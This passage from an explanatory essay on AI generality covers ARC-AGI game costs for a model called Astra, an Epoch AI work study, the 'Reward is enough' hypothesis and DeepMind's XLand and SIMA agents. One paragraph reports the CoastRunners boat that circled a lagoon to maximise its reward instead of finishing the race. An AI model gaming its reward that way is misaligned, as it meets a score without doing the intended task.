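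People still cost less than AI on these games. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. The benchmark's designers had planned more than 150 games. If Astra's 99.9% run had covered 150, it would have cost about $125 a game. It probably covered fewer, which would make the cost per game higher.

When OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked the creation of AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize made no such claim. Its games always respond to the same action in the same way and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so in this case it did not raise the standard afterwards.

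In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on ordinary work tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the study. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index of general capabilities. A model can therefore learn an unfamiliar game faster than most people and still fall below an employer's standard for ordinary work. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

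### "Reward is enough"

Chollet's remedy assumes that developers have to measure flexibility to get it. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, argued that an agent could acquire general intelligence by maximising a single reward, if its environment is rich enough. Their example is a squirrel whose reward is having enough food. To get that food, it has to recognise nuts, climb, remember where it buried its stores, keep other squirrels from stealing them and prepare for winter. Nobody needs to reward these abilities separately, because a squirrel without them would go hungry.

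The boat in CoastRunners also maximised a single reward, but it learned only to circle a lagoon because nothing in the game discouraged this. Silver and colleagues could reply that the game wasn't a rich enough environment. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since its defenders can blame any failure on the environment. Silver and colleagues also don't claim to know how much experience an agent would need, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce intelligence.

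The two positions are closer than they first appear, since Chollet credits natural selection with producing adaptable brains. The remaining disagreement is about whether developers can engineer an environment so varied that general ability is the easiest way to a high score, or whether training will always lead to an easier shortcut.

DeepMind has tested this by training agents on very large numbers of games. Its XLand project, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), used a simulated three-dimensional world of ramps, blocks and coloured shapes. Software generated hundreds of thousands of games, such as keeping a purple ball close to a yellow pyramid while other players tried to prevent it. The trained agents could make progress in hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which the researchers had kept out of training. When they had no ready solution, they often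 tried different actions until they reached the goal. But the new games used the same shapes and physics as the old ones, and the agents received a description of the goal, so they were still generalising within one designed world.

A follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), hid some of the rules from the agent, which might have to discover, for instance, that two objects turn into a third when they touch. The agent improved over a handful of attempts without any change to its parameters, about as quickly as human players did. The reward was simple, but the rules varied too much to memorise, so the agent got more reward by learning to experiment. The Rubik's cube hand adapted to new physics for much the same reason. These results are good evidence for the principle behind *Reward is enough*, though the environments were far smaller than a squirrel's.

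DeepMind's SIMA agents play commercial video games, which were not built for research. The first version, from 2024, learned mainly by imitating people following written instructions. Agents trained on several games did better than agents trained on one, and had some success in a game they had never played. The separate networks trained for the Atari benchmark could not transfer what they learned in this way. SIMA 2, from 2025, adds Google's language model Gemini and does considerably better in unfamiliar games, but still falls short of human players.

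SIMA 2 is weak evidence that reward is enough, because much of its ability comes from text and pictures that people produced. Astra is weak evidence too, because developers usually train such models to predict text, which contains a great deal of human reasoning, before rewarding them for correct answers or completed tasks. ARC Prize also does not report how much practice Astra had on similar puzzle games. These models do suggest that training on simple objectives can produce the ability to learn new games when the training material is varied enough. No one has tested, at anything like the same scale, whether reward could do this without the text.
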